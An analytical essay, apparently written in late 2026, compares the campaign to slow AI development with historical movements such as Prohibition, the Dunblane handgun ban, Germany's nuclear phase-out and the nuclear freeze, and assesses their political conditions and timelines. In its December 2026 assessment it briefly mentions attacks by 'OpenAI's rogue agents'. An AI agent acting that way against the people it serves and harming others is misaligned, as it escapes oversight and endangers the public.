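The objection to a bipartisan strategy is that Republicans may agree only to something weak. Spicer's proposal would bind companies to rules they have already accepted, and a compromise like that could let both parties claim to have acted while AI development continued at full speed. Competition between the parties might be more useful than compromise, because each has a reason to offer more than the other if both believe they can still win the issue. Spicer wants his party to take the issue back, and Carlson feared that Vance would claim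 it first.

The two strategies conflict most in 2027 and 2028. Democrats seeking the presidential nomination will gain from blaming Trump for AI's dangers, but any binding law in those years will need support from him or a large part of his party. Groups that want AI slowed may do better to leave the attacks to the candidates and spend their own effort on Republicans such as DeSantis, who already want AI regulated. If polls in 2027 show Republican support for a slower pace well below the 66 percent of spring 2026, that approach will be much harder, and the 2028 Democratic primaries will matter more.

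## Movements that won restrictions within a few years

Some movements have won binding national laws within two or three years. Germany's parliament voted to close the country's nuclear plants less than four months after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and Britain banned nearly all handguns within two years of a school shooting. The campaign to add a ban on alcohol to the US Constitution took almost six years. Most of these victories came quickly only after campaigners had spent years building organizations and winning over politicians.

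### The Anti-Saloon League and Prohibition

The Anti-Saloon League began in Ohio in 1893 with the single aim of ending the alcohol trade. Other temperance groups had diluted that message with causes from vegetarianism to forest conservation, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*. The League ran no candidates and asked its supporters, many of whom it reached through churches, to vote for whichever candidate would back its bills, regardless of party.

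Wayne Wheeler, who led the Anti-Saloon League's campaigns in Ohio and later its lobbying in Washington, told a journalist, "I do it the way the bosses do it, with minorities." A minority that would lose a referendum on alcohol can decide a close race between two candidates if its members vote together. Such discipline raises two of the numbers in the earlier vote-shift formula. Suppose 3 percent of voters decide on one issue, all of them want the same thing, and half would otherwise have backed the other candidate. The margin moves by 3 points, compared with 1.1 points in the AI example, where the same share of voters were less united and less willing to leave their party.

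Ohio provided the best evidence that the method worked. The Anti-Saloon League opposed 70 sitting state legislators from both parties and defeated them all. In 1905 it held more than 300 rallies against Governor Myron Herrick, a Republican who had won by a record margin two years before but had then weakened its bill on local saloon bans. Herrick lost while every other Republican on the statewide ballot won, so an unpopular party cannot explain his defeat, though he may have had other enemies. No race in 2026 has yet produced evidence this clear about AI.

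The League spent its first two decades mainly on "local option" laws, which let the voters of a town or county ban alcohol sales. By 1913 nearly half the area of the United States was dry, according to Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011). The data center votes of 2026 look like the start of a similar strategy, but refusing a data center does not restrict AI itself, whereas dry towns banned the same thing that the League later got banned nationally.

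The Anti-Saloon League announced its campaign for a constitutional amendment establishing national prohibition in April 1913. Liquor taxes had supplied as much as 40 percent of federal revenue, but the new income tax could replace them. Westerville Public Library's *The March to National Prohibition* recounts that in December more than 4,000 supporters marched to the Capitol and handed two members of Congress a drafted amendment. A year later the House voted for it by 197 to 190, far short of the two-thirds it needed.

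In a single year before the 1916 elections, the Anti-Saloon League spent the equivalent of more than $50 million in 2010 dollars. The Senate passed the Prohibition amendment in August 1917 by 65 to 20, with large majorities of both parties in favor, according to Fascinating Politics' *How They Voted* (2025). The House passed it in December, and on January 16, 1919, Nebraska became the thirty-sixth state to ratify it, which made it part of the Constitution. *Constitutional Choices* (2018) argues that neither national party had supported the amendment, because each had to manage divisions among its own voters.

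Accounts differ on how much of this was due to the elections. Wheeler recalled a decade later that the League knew on election night in 1916 that it had won, and Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* also dates the two-thirds majorities to that election. *Going Dry* considers Prohibition unlikely without America's entry into the First World War in April 1917, which let the League publicly accuse brewers of being pro-German and wasting grain.

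Resch and Schneer (2022), in *Policy Consequences of Civil Society*, tested the effect of the war by comparing the House votes of 1914 and 1917, which were on nearly identical amendments. German-Americans were among the best-organized opponents of Prohibition, and the study measured their organization in each district by counting their clubs, newspapers and petitions to Congress. In 1914, representatives from districts with stronger German-American organization were less likely to vote for Prohibition, even after controlling for party, region and the size of the German population. The relationship was strongest in districts with moderately large German-American populations. Bouton and colleagues found something similar with guns, where only medium-sized groups of pro-gun voters changed how senators voted.

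During the First World War, federal, state and local governments suppressed German-language newspapers and associations. Resch and Schneer estimate that this suppression and anti-German feeling switched 11 to 30 House votes on the Prohibition amendment from no to yes. The amendment passed 282 to 128, and it would have failed if nine of the yes votes had been no.

The League's own pressure had therefore probably won a simple majority by 1914, and the war brought the remaining votes it needed. A simple majority in each chamber might be enough for an ordinary law limiting AI, but only if the president signed it and no senators used Senate rules to block it.

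Prohibition heavily burdened a large industry and millions of drinkers, many of them immigrants in cities. The United States repealed it in December 1933, less than 14 years after it took effect.

### From an oil spill to the Clean Air Act

On January 28, 1969, an offshore well near Santa Barbara, California, blew out, eventually spilling 80,000 to 100,000 barrels of oil. National television showed the blackened beaches and dying birds. On December 31, 1970, President Richard Nixon signed a Clean Air Act that required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90 percent by the mid-1970s.

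The oil spill helped clean air legislation, even though it had little to do with car exhaust, because the public was starting to see all kinds of pollution as one problem and because Congress could build on earlier work. Congress had passed weaker air pollution laws in 1963, 1965 and 1967, and Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, had led hearings on the subject for years. An accident involving AI might likewise help whichever AI bill was furthest along, even one that would not have prevented the accident.

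Public concern had been growing at least since Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*. Gallup asked Americans to choose from a list the three national problems that most needed the government's attention. The share choosing air and water pollution rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970. About 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day on April 22, 1970. The historian Adam Rome counted events at roughly 1,500 colleges and 10,000 schools.

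Environmental Action, a group that grew out of Earth Day, then named a "Dirty Dozen" of House members with poor environmental records. Seven lost that year, including George Fallon, chairman of the House Public Works Committee, who lost his Democratic primary. The campaign became famous as proof that the environment could decide elections, but the defeats could at most have influenced the final negotiations between the chambers over the law. The House had passed its version in June by 374 to 1, and the Senate passed a stricter one in September by 73 to 0.

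Competition for the presidency probably mattered more. Muskie was a likely opponent for Nixon in 1972, and researchers working for the activist Ralph Nader had just accused him of being soft on polluters. In a 1985 article, Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that Nixon and Muskie each kept proposing tougher terms than the other to win credit, until the law was stricter than either had first wanted. The parties weren't divided on the issue, so each could hope to become the one voters trusted on it.

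The carmakers were in a poor position to resist. The Justice Department had sued the largest of them in January 1969 for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled that fall. After that, they could not easily argue that the industry would act on its own. They paid for the new equipment first and then passed much of the cost on to car buyers, who had no separate vote on it. Regulators and Congress later postponed the deadlines, and new cars did not meet the main standards until around 1980.

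### Handguns after Dunblane

On March 13, 1996, a man with legally owned handguns killed 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland. Three local women started a petition for a handgun ban, The Independent reported. It gathered about 700,000 signatures by the summer. In a poll cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *A Shot in the Dark?*, 72 percent of Britons favored a ban.

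Many politicians did not support a handgun ban. Six Conservatives on a House of Commons committee outvoted five Labour members and issued a report in which they predicted only a "minimal" gain in public safety from a ban and warned against "panic legislation", according to The Independent's *Complacency under fire*. The Liberal Democrats' conference voted against a ban by 366 to 357, Times Higher Education reported. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the official inquiry, did not recommend a complete ban either.

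In October the Conservative government went further than Cullen and proposed banning all handguns except those of the smallest common caliber, .22. The ban would cover about 160,000 of the 200,000 legally owned handguns. An election was due by the following May, and Labour had taken up much of the petitioners' case. By then, The Independent wrote, the question was "how many to ban" rather than whether to ban guns.

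Michael Forsyth, the cabinet minister for Scotland, pressed his colleagues to act. He held his seat in the Dunblane area by one of the smallest margins in Parliament, according to the University of Brighton's *Dunblane massacre 20 years on*. He had also made commitments to bereaved families, so fear of losing his seat, as he did in 1997, may not have been his main reason.

The first ban became law on February 27, 1997. Before the election that May, 97 percent of Labour's candidates told campaigners that they favored a complete ban, The Independent reported. Labour won in a landslide, and its government extended the ban to .22 pistols in November. Voters had more pressing reasons to choose Labour, so the wider ban became law without being a decisive electoral issue.

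An earlier massacre had produced a weaker law. In August 1987 a gunman killed 16 people in Hungerford, England, with rifles and a pistol. Parliament banned most semi-automatic rifles but left handguns legal. According to Smithsonian magazine, the gun lobby was effective after Hungerford but could not hold out in 1996. Election timing may also have mattered, because Hungerford came two months after a general election and Dunblane less than 14 months before one. But most of the Dunblane victims were five or six years old, and two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of timing from that of public horror at the children's deaths.

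Britain's handgun ban took guns from a small number of owners, whom the government compensated, and almost everyone else gave up nothing. Britain already licensed handguns, so the police knew who had them. No government has a comparable register of all the chips that could train a frontier AI system.

### Germany after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Four days later, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium and the immediate closure of Germany's oldest reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state*. On June 30, the lower house of parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all of Germany's reactors by 2022.

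The movement behind this was decades old. Protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Wyhl in the mid-1970s, and the Greens, founded in 1980 as an anti-nuclear party, were in the federal government from 1998 to 2005. That government set a timetable for closing the reactors, and Merkel's coalition did not extend it until October 2010. After Fukushima, she could return to a policy that officials and power companies had already worked out in detail.

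The parties had been sharply divided over nuclear power, with Merkel's Christian Democrats and their Free Democratic allies for it and the opposition against it. Schneider (2025), in *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games*, reviews explanations of why this division ended so fast. Some researchers attribute it to a real change of belief among leading politicians, and others to competition with the Greens for votes.

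A state election in Baden-Württemberg on March 27 is central to the dispute. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24.2 percent and took over a state that the Christian Democrats had governed for 58 years. Merkel told reporters that the debate over Fukushima "was clearly what led to our defeat", according to PRI (2011). The Christian Science Monitor's *How Germany's Greens rose from radical fringe to ruling power* notes that an unpopular railway project in Stuttgart, the state capital, had also helped the Greens.

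The defeat came 12 days after the moratorium, but fear of defeat could have prompted the moratorium. Some scholars reject this explanation because they consider state elections secondary to federal strategy. Schneider replies that Merkel mentions the approaching state elections and a 45-kilometer human chain of protesters in her memoir when she explains why the government could not carry on as before. He finds electoral motives more plausible than a change of belief, though nobody can observe either directly. The result in Baden-Württemberg may then have made it harder to reopen the plants when the three-month moratorium ended.

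In *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, Meyer and Schoen (2015) used surveys from before and after the Fukushima accident to estimate how the reversal on nuclear power affected Merkel's party. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from −5 (close all nuclear plants immediately) to +5 (build more). The average position of Christian Democratic supporters moved from about +1.5 in the summer of 2010 to about −1.3 days after the accident, the largest shift among any party's supporters.

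Most Germans doubted that the government had really changed its mind. In May, only about 12 percent of opposition supporters believed it had, compared with 60 percent of Christian Democrats. Merkel therefore had little chance of winning new voters, but she could keep her own. Meyer and Schoen estimated in a simulation that if the party had kept its old position, 9 to 14 percent of its core supporters would no longer have planned to vote for it. They consider this a low estimate because the simulation does not account for how hard the other parties would have campaigned on the issue.

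If an AI accident alarmed Republican voters, President Trump could be in a similar position. Few Democrats would trust a change of policy from him, but his own supporters probably would.

Power companies bore most of the direct cost, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. In 2013 a court ruled that the March 2011 order to close one of the plants had been unlawful, but by then parliament had already closed the plant for good.

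### UKIP and the European referendum

The UK Independence Party (UKIP) was founded in 1993 to take Britain out of the European Union, not to restrict an industry. It is relevant here because it changed national policy without ever holding more than two seats in the House of Commons.

British constituencies elect whoever gets the most votes, so a Conservative who lost a few thousand supporters to UKIP could lose the seat to Labour. Conservative MPs who disliked the European Union also had their own reasons to push for a referendum on membership. In October 2011, after a public petition led to a debate, 81 of them defied Prime Minister David Cameron and voted for one. UKIP rose to around 10 percent in polls during the following year. In January 2013 Cameron promised a referendum if his party won a majority.

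Cameron's promise of a referendum did not stop UKIP at first. It won the most votes in Britain's 2014 elections to the European Parliament, and two Conservative MPs defected to it. In the May 2015 general election it got 12.6 percent of the vote but only one seat, and Cameron's Conservatives won a narrow majority. Parliament passed the referendum law that December, and 52 percent voted to leave the EU on June 23, 2016.

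When Cameron promised the referendum, Europe was not a leading concern for most voters, and far more named immigration. Robert Ford and Matthew Goodwin, in *Revolt on the Right* (2014), describe how UKIP gained support by connecting the two. Supporters of slowing AI could try to connect it to jobs or electricity bills in the same way, but voters might then accept a remedy for those problems that left AI's pace unchanged. Tim Bale, a historian of the Conservative Party, has argued that Conservative politicians had encouraged hostility to the European Union before UKIP benefited from it. UKIP's threat therefore helped bring about the referendum but was not the only cause.

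Cameron had promised a referendum, which was easy to put into law, but his government had prepared no plan for leaving the EU. Parliament argued over the terms for more than three years, and Britain left on January 31, 2020. The costs, mostly in trade, were spread across the economy. A candidate who won on a promise to slow AI without having drafted a rule could face a similar delay, and there may not be time for one if AI advances quickly.

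### How long the victories took

A campaign's start date is partly a matter of choice. The table counts the time to the alcohol ban from the League's announcement in 1913, to the referendum from the Commons vote in 2011, and to each of the other three laws from the accident or shooting that preceded it. The last column adds each interval to September 2026, when warnings from AI companies made slowing AI a national subject.

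| Law | Time to binding law | Time since the movement began | Same interval from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear phase-out | under 4 months | 36 years (protests at Wyhl) | January 2027 |
| British handgun ban | 11 months for most, 20 for the rest | under 2 years | August 2027 to May 2028 |
| US Clean Air Act | 23 months | 8 years (*Silent Spring*) | August 2028 |
| UK referendum law | 4 years 2 months | 22 years (UKIP) | November 2030 |
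| Prohibition | 5 years 9 months | 26 years (the League) | June 2032 |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the starting date chosen. Members of Congress had been introducing Prohibition amendments since 1876, and the British gun control campaign could be dated from the Hungerford shootings in 1987. The call to pause AI dates from 2023, so it has had less time than any of these movements took to win restrictions, except the one after Dunblane.

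The three quickest laws all followed sudden disasters, and the two that didn't took more than four years. Five cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern is discouraging for a slowdown if powerful AI arrives soon. If AI that can do most office and research work arrives around the end of 2028, a movement that took as long as the League or UKIP did would succeed too late. A movement as quick as any of the other three would succeed before the next president takes office, so Trump would have to sign the law or Congress would have to override his veto.

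### Which conditions recur

Five conditions appear in most of these cases, though only two of the five movements had all of them.

| Condition | Prohibition | Clean air | Handguns | Nuclear power | EU referendum | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible threat to incumbents | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Focusing event | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
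| Prepared proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Weak or divided opponents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Government able to act alone | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2015 | No |

To some degree, all five movements threatened people in office, had a proposal ready, and faced weak or divided opponents. The threat was weakest for clean air, where Congress voted before most of the Dirty Dozen lost. To threaten officeholders, the League used a bloc of voters who could switch parties, UKIP ran as a rival party, and British gun campaigners relied on an opposition that was already likely to win.

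The referendum on leaving the European Union happened without a focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm. The proposal for holding the referendum was ready, but the one for leaving was not. For the campaign against alcohol, the First World War was only a partial substitute for a focusing event, because it discredited the people who defended alcohol but did not make alcohol more harmful.

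UKIP also faced the strongest opponents, including the leaders of all the main parties and much of business. These opponents all wanted to stay in the European Union but disagreed about whether to hold a referendum, and Labour stopped opposing one after it lost the 2015 election.

In the United States, Prohibition needed two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the Clean Air Act needed a Republican president and a Democratic Congress to agree. Both passed with large majorities from both parties, which had not yet divided over either issue. In Germany and Britain, a government with a parliamentary majority could pass the law on its own once its leaders decided to, even where the parties had been far apart.

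All five movements were chosen because they succeeded, so the conditions they met don't show how likely a movement to slow AI is to succeed. If five other movements met the same conditions and failed, the success rate would be 50 percent, and if 45 did, it would be 10 percent. The nuclear freeze and background checks for gun buyers had large majorities behind them and still stalled in Congress. The labels in the table also depend on hindsight, because opponents look weak once they have lost. In 1914 the brewers and their German-American allies still looked strong enough to stop the Prohibition amendment.

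### Where AI stood in December 2026

The threat to incumbents was unproven. Every candidate whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attacked in the general election lost, but nearly all of them were Republicans in a very bad year for the party. The League, by contrast, could point to a governor who lost while the rest of his ticket won. A similar result in the 2028 primaries, where party loyalty matters less, would make the threat much more credible.

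AI has caused an alarming incident but no disaster. The attacks by OpenAI's rogue agents may be closer to a near miss at a nuclear plant than to Fukushima.

Supporters of a slowdown had not agreed on a single proposal, and their ideas ranged from speed limits on self-improvement to a ban on superintelligence. The League, by contrast, had chosen its wording four years before Congress passed the amendment. If an accident came in 2027, Congress would probably take up the bill that was easiest to pass, and the polls on safety standards suggest that bill would not slow AI much.

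The division within the industry was perhaps the most favorable sign. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI had funded rival political networks, and the heads of several companies had publicly agreed that the pace of AI development was a problem. Like carmakers in 1970, AI companies were finding it harder to claim that nothing needed to change. But they are much richer than the British gun lobby was, and some may support rules mainly to shape them.

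A Democratic Congress could not restrict AI on its own before 2029, because it would face Trump's veto. Nixon also faced a Congress run by the other party, but he expected to run again in 1972 and did not want voters to see Muskie as the leader on the environment. Trump cannot run for another term, so the same kind of pressure would have to work on Republicans who still face elections, including Vice President Vance if he seeks the presidency.

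## Popular causes that stalled

Lists of successful movements leave out the ones that had the same advantages and lost. Campaigns to freeze the nuclear arms race, expand background checks on gun buyers and label genetically modified food all had at least 70 percent support in national polls, more than most surveys find for slowing AI. None got the binding national rule it asked for.

### The nuclear freeze

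In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, and several peace groups called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, they planned to win over peace groups, then larger organizations, then the general public, and only then take the issue into elections.

Supporters in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot that November, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan, who wanted to build more nuclear weapons. Voters could support the freeze and still vote for its leading opponent.

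After Reagan took office, his arms buildup and his officials' talk of winning a nuclear war helped the nuclear freeze movement grow quickly. Nearly a million people rallied in New York on June 12, 1982. That fall a third of American voters could vote on the freeze, many of them in the ten states that had it on the ballot. It won in all of those states but Arizona. California approved it with 52 percent of the vote and, on the same day, elected Pete Wilson, who opposed it, to the Senate.

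Five national polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent for the freeze and 20 percent against, a much more favorable result than California's. But Californians had seen advertisements warning that the Soviet Union would cheat. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argued that Americans had long opposed any agreement that left their country weaker or trusted the Soviets to police themselves. Some of the 72 percent probably supported a freeze on the assumption that it would not weaken the United States or rely on Soviet self-policing.

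The White House took the movement seriously. Robert McFarlane, who ran a group of officials set up to counter it, later told Wittner he had seen it as a possible threat to Reagan's re-election. Maar found memos in which one aide advised against mocking freeze supporters and another suggested borrowing their language to win some of them over. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In March 1983 he proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, soon nicknamed Star Wars, which gave people who feared nuclear war something else to support.

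Congress offered another substitute in May 1983, when the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 to 149. It left the American and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to freeze their weapons. Later that month Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Members could tell voters they had supported the freeze without stopping any weapons. The Senate rejected the resolution that fall.

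In 1982 the Federation of American Scientists predicted that legislators who blocked the freeze might suffer at the polls as opponents of the anti-abortion movement had. Two years later the Democratic platform endorsed the freeze, and the movement's political arm campaigned against Reagan. He won 49 states. Maar blames the weakened resolution and the missile shield, and adds that Walter Mondale, the Democratic nominee, failed to make arms control a defining issue. The economy was also growing fast. Reagan had softened his tone by then, so voters who cared about nuclear war may have seen less difference between the candidates than they would have in 1982.

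### Did the freeze lead to arms control anyway?

Wittner, a historian sympathetic to the movement, believes it succeeded in the end. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy their medium-range land-based missiles, and by late 1992 both countries had stopped testing nuclear weapons.

His best evidence is that in the fall of 1983 Reagan privately told his secretary of state that if arms control "remains an issue", he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev met leaders of the freeze campaign and said that antiwar groups had influenced his thinking.

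Protesters in Europe may have shaped the terms of the treaty. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets removed theirs, a proposal known as the zero option. According to History News Network, an American official told an activist that evening that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. Most observers thought Reagan expected the Soviets to refuse, but the treaty six years later closely resembled his offer.

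Other historians give the movement little credit. Paul Lettow, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, argue that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. Many of his supporters instead credit the arms buildup, which they think forced the Soviets to negotiate. Maar replies that accounts centered on Reagan's convictions leave out how much his staff worried about public opinion.

The timing supports Maar's account of Reagan's rhetoric, since Reagan changed his language within weeks of two senators announcing a freeze resolution. It is weaker evidence that the movement led to the treaties, because when Gorbachev took power in 1985, the movement was fading and Reagan could not run again. The movement probably made negotiations more attractive to Reagan, but the treaties also required a Soviet leader who wanted them.

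Even if Wittner is right, the first treaty came more than seven years after Forsberg's proposal. The same delay after the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause would last until late 2030, near the end of the period that short timelines cover.

### Background checks after Newtown

On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at an elementary school in Newtown, Connecticut. Four months later, a compromise amendment on background checks by Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, failed in the Senate. Licensed gun dealers already had to check buyers' backgrounds. According to The Washington Times (2013), the amendment would have extended the checks to gun shows and online sales while exempting in-person private sales. More than 90 percent of Americans supported checks on all gun buyers, according to WHYY's *Toomey background check amendment fails in Senate*.

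The amendment got 54 votes on April 17, 2013, and needed 60. It had 55 supporters, counting the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, who voted no so that he could bring it up again (Roll Call, *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal*, 2013). Without the 60-vote requirement, the amendment would have passed, though the Republican House might well have blocked the measure afterward.

Brookings' *Defeat of Toomey-Manchin* (2013) accused 45 senators of fearing groups that spoke for a tenth of the public. Crosswalk reported that the National Rifle Association had threatened to defeat senators who voted yes. Four Democrats besides Reid voted no, and three of them faced re-election the next year, according to MPR News' *Gun control loses* (2013). This fits Bouton and colleagues' finding that some Democratic senators turned against gun control as their elections approached.

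Fear was not the only reason senators voted no. The fourth Democrat, Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota, had just won a six-year term. Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi presented his vote as a defense of the Constitution in *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks* (2013), and many Republicans probably would have voted no without pressure.

Voting against the background check measure in April 2013 didn't protect Democratic senators Mark Begich of Alaska and Mark Pryor of Arkansas, who both lost in 2014. Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Kay Hagan of North Carolina, who had voted for it, lost too. Democrats did badly nearly everywhere that year, and it is hard to see any effect of the vote in these results. The gun lobby's threat worked because senators believed it when they voted, before anyone could test it.

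Many supporters of background checks also did not care much about this bill. In a Pew Research Center and Washington Post poll taken days after the vote, only 47 percent of Americans were angry or disappointed about the outcome, while 39 percent were relieved or very happy. Some people who favored checks in principle must have disliked the bill or distrusted what might follow it.

State ballot measures also suggest that support for wider background checks on gun sales was weaker than the 90 percent found in polls. In 2016, Nevada voters approved wider checks with just over 50 percent, and Maine voters rejected them, with 48 percent in favor. Voters could support these measures without abandoning a party or candidate. About two-thirds of Americans say AI is moving too fast, so supporters of a slowdown have much less room for a similar drop.

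Congress passed a gun law in June 2022, nine years after the Manchin-Toomey vote and a month after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas. The law toughened background checks on buyers under 21 and required more sellers to get a license, which obliges them to run checks. It still did not require checks on all gun sales.

### Labels on genetically modified food

In a 2013 New York Times poll, 93 percent of Americans wanted labels on food containing genetically modified ingredients. But few people seemed to think about the subject unless someone asked. When Rutgers University researchers asked that year what information was missing from food labels, 7 percent mentioned genetic modification. In the same survey, 73 percent said yes when asked directly whether the government should require labels on food with genetically modified ingredients.

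Some of the support was also poorly informed. In a 2015 survey by the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, about 80 percent of respondents favored mandatory labels on food containing DNA, even though nearly all food contains it. Support for labels on genetically modified food was only about two points higher.

In a September 2012 poll, 61 percent of California voters supported a labeling measure and 25 percent opposed it. Food and seed companies then spent about $45 million to defeat it, roughly five times what its supporters spent. They advertised that labels would raise a family's grocery bill by hundreds of dollars a year. The measure lost in November, with 48.6 percent in favor. Washington State voters narrowly rejected a similar measure in 2013, and Oregon's lost by fewer than 900 votes in 2014.

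In California, a 36-point lead for labeling genetically modified food disappeared in about two months. Opponents only had to persuade voters that labels would cost them money, not that the food was good. Most voters have not yet heard a comparable campaign against slowing AI.

Supporters did better in Vermont, where the governor signed a labeling law in May 2014 that took effect on July 1, 2016. Large companies did not want to make separate packages for a state with about 0.2 percent of the country's population. Several, including General Mills and Campbell Soup, announced that they would label their products nationwide, so the law briefly changed what shoppers saw in stores across the country.

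The industry had been asking Congress for a single national standard. On July 29, 2016, four weeks after Vermont's rule took effect, President Obama signed a law that canceled state labeling rules. It required companies to disclose genetically modified ingredients but let them do so with a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone, and it gave companies until 2022 to comply fully. The Senate had passed it 63 to 30, with support from both parties. Members who voted for it could say they had given the public mandatory disclosure.

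### Which case AI most resembles

The three causes broke down in different places, and slowing AI shares some of the problems of each.

| Obstacle | Nuclear freeze | Background checks | Food labels | Closest case for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few supporters voted on the issue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Food labels |
| Intense opponents | White House and its allies | Organized gun owners | Food and seed companies | Food labels |
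| Weak substitute | Non-binding resolution, missile shield | No | Scannable codes | Nuclear freeze |
| More than a simple majority needed | Not what stopped it | 60 Senate votes | Not what stopped it | Background checks |
| Another country had to agree | Yes | No | No | Nuclear freeze, in part |

AI's salience looks most like that of labeling genetically modified food. Most people favor action on either issue when a pollster raises it, but few mention it themselves. The resemblance may not last, because AI could take Americans' jobs or cause a serious accident, while few ever had reason to think genetically modified food had harmed them.

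The opponents of slowing AI also resemble the food industry more than the gun lobby. They have a lot of money, but no known group of voters is ready to punish a politician for slowing AI. An incumbent who supports a slowdown therefore has less to fear than a rural Democrat did in 2013. Unlike the food companies, which were mostly united, the AI industry is divided. Opposition could still spread beyond the industry if a slowdown took away something people already used, or if people believed an advertisement saying it would.

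President Trump's accord with six AI companies could work like Reagan's missile shield, by signalling to worried voters that the president has acted. Safety standards could be an even stronger substitute, since most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred them to a temporary ban. Trump has less reason to offer any substitute than Reagan did in 1983, because he has no re-election campaign to protect.

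An AI slowdown differs most from the freeze in how much it depends on foreign agreement. Reagan could reject the freeze by declining to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union could have refused it too. Congress can limit American AI developers without China's permission, and most of the leading developers are American. But opponents would argue, much as Reagan did, that stopping would leave the country at the mercy of a rival. Forsberg could answer that the two sides had roughly equal arsenals and would both stop. Supporters of a US-only slowdown would have to argue that the country can safely lose some of its lead.

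### How often majorities get their way

Three failures are also no basis for estimating the odds of success. Researchers get better estimates by starting with a long list of proposals and checking which ones became policy.

The best-known list, used in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), covers 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy. Within four years, the government had made about 30 percent of the changes that a narrow majority of the public wanted and about 43 percent of those that 80 percent wanted.

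Support for slowing AI, at about two-thirds, falls between those levels, which would suggest odds of a little over one in three. Those odds may be about right for a modest rule, but they are probably too optimistic for a strict limit on AI, because the list includes many smaller changes that threatened no powerful industry.

Gilens and Page also tried to separate the influence of middle-income Americans, Americans at the 90th income percentile (about $146,000 a year), and prominent interest groups. With the other two held constant, the chance of a policy change was about 30 percent whether few or most middle-income people wanted it. As support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from 18 to 45 percent. The chance was only 16 percent when five interest groups strongly opposed a change and none favored it.

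Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, has disputed this for more than a decade. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015), he argued that policy usually ends up close to what the middle class wants, because the middle class and the affluent mostly want the same things. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the two groups do not agree often enough for middle-income Americans to be satisfied with the results.

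Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that Gilens's earlier work can hide real influence because it looked only at policies on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 points. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog gave an example. Suppose the government weighs the views of rich and poor equally. If 30 percent of the poor and 70 percent of the rich favor one policy, and the figures are reversed for another, both policies have the same chance of passing. Someone who looked only at the poor would see their support rise from 30 to 70 percent with no effect, and would wrongly conclude that their views did not count.

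The results of the later method, which Gilens and Page used, depend heavily on how researchers correct for measurement error, because middle-income and affluent Americans' views are so alike in these surveys (the correlation is 0.94). When Enns treated the public as one group, its opinion predicted policy about as well as the positions of interest groups did.

Gelman (2026) accepts the statistical point but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much, since few people question that the very rich have more influence than everyone else. Enns agrees that the very rich may have more influence and that these surveys cannot measure it. This limitation matters for AI because several of the industry's largest political donors are billionaires. The dispute does not affect the 30 and 43 percent figures, which are simple counts for the public as a whole.

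State governments do not follow majorities much more reliably. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, used national surveys to estimate opinion in each state on 39 policies, including abortion, health care and education. State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, though greater support made a policy much more likely. Both findings can be true if, for example, states tend to adopt a policy only once about two-thirds of their voters want it, so a 55 percent majority still loses. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* found that states were more likely to move toward public opinion when the majority was large.

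Individual legislators do somewhat better, voting with majority opinion 66 percent of the time in Matsusaka's sample. A popular bill can therefore win the votes of most legislators who consider it and still be stopped by a committee, the other chamber or a presidential veto.

Polls leave out the many proposals that pollsters never ask about. *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner 2008) summarizes a study of a random sample of 98 issues on which groups lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2002. Baumgartner and four colleagues interviewed 315 people and followed each issue for four years.

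| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 issues | 13 issues |
| Significant change | 17 issues | 27 issues |

Most campaigns for change had achieved nothing after four years. But policy did change on 40 issues, and the change was significant on 27 of them, so a long period without progress does not mean that any eventual law will be weak.

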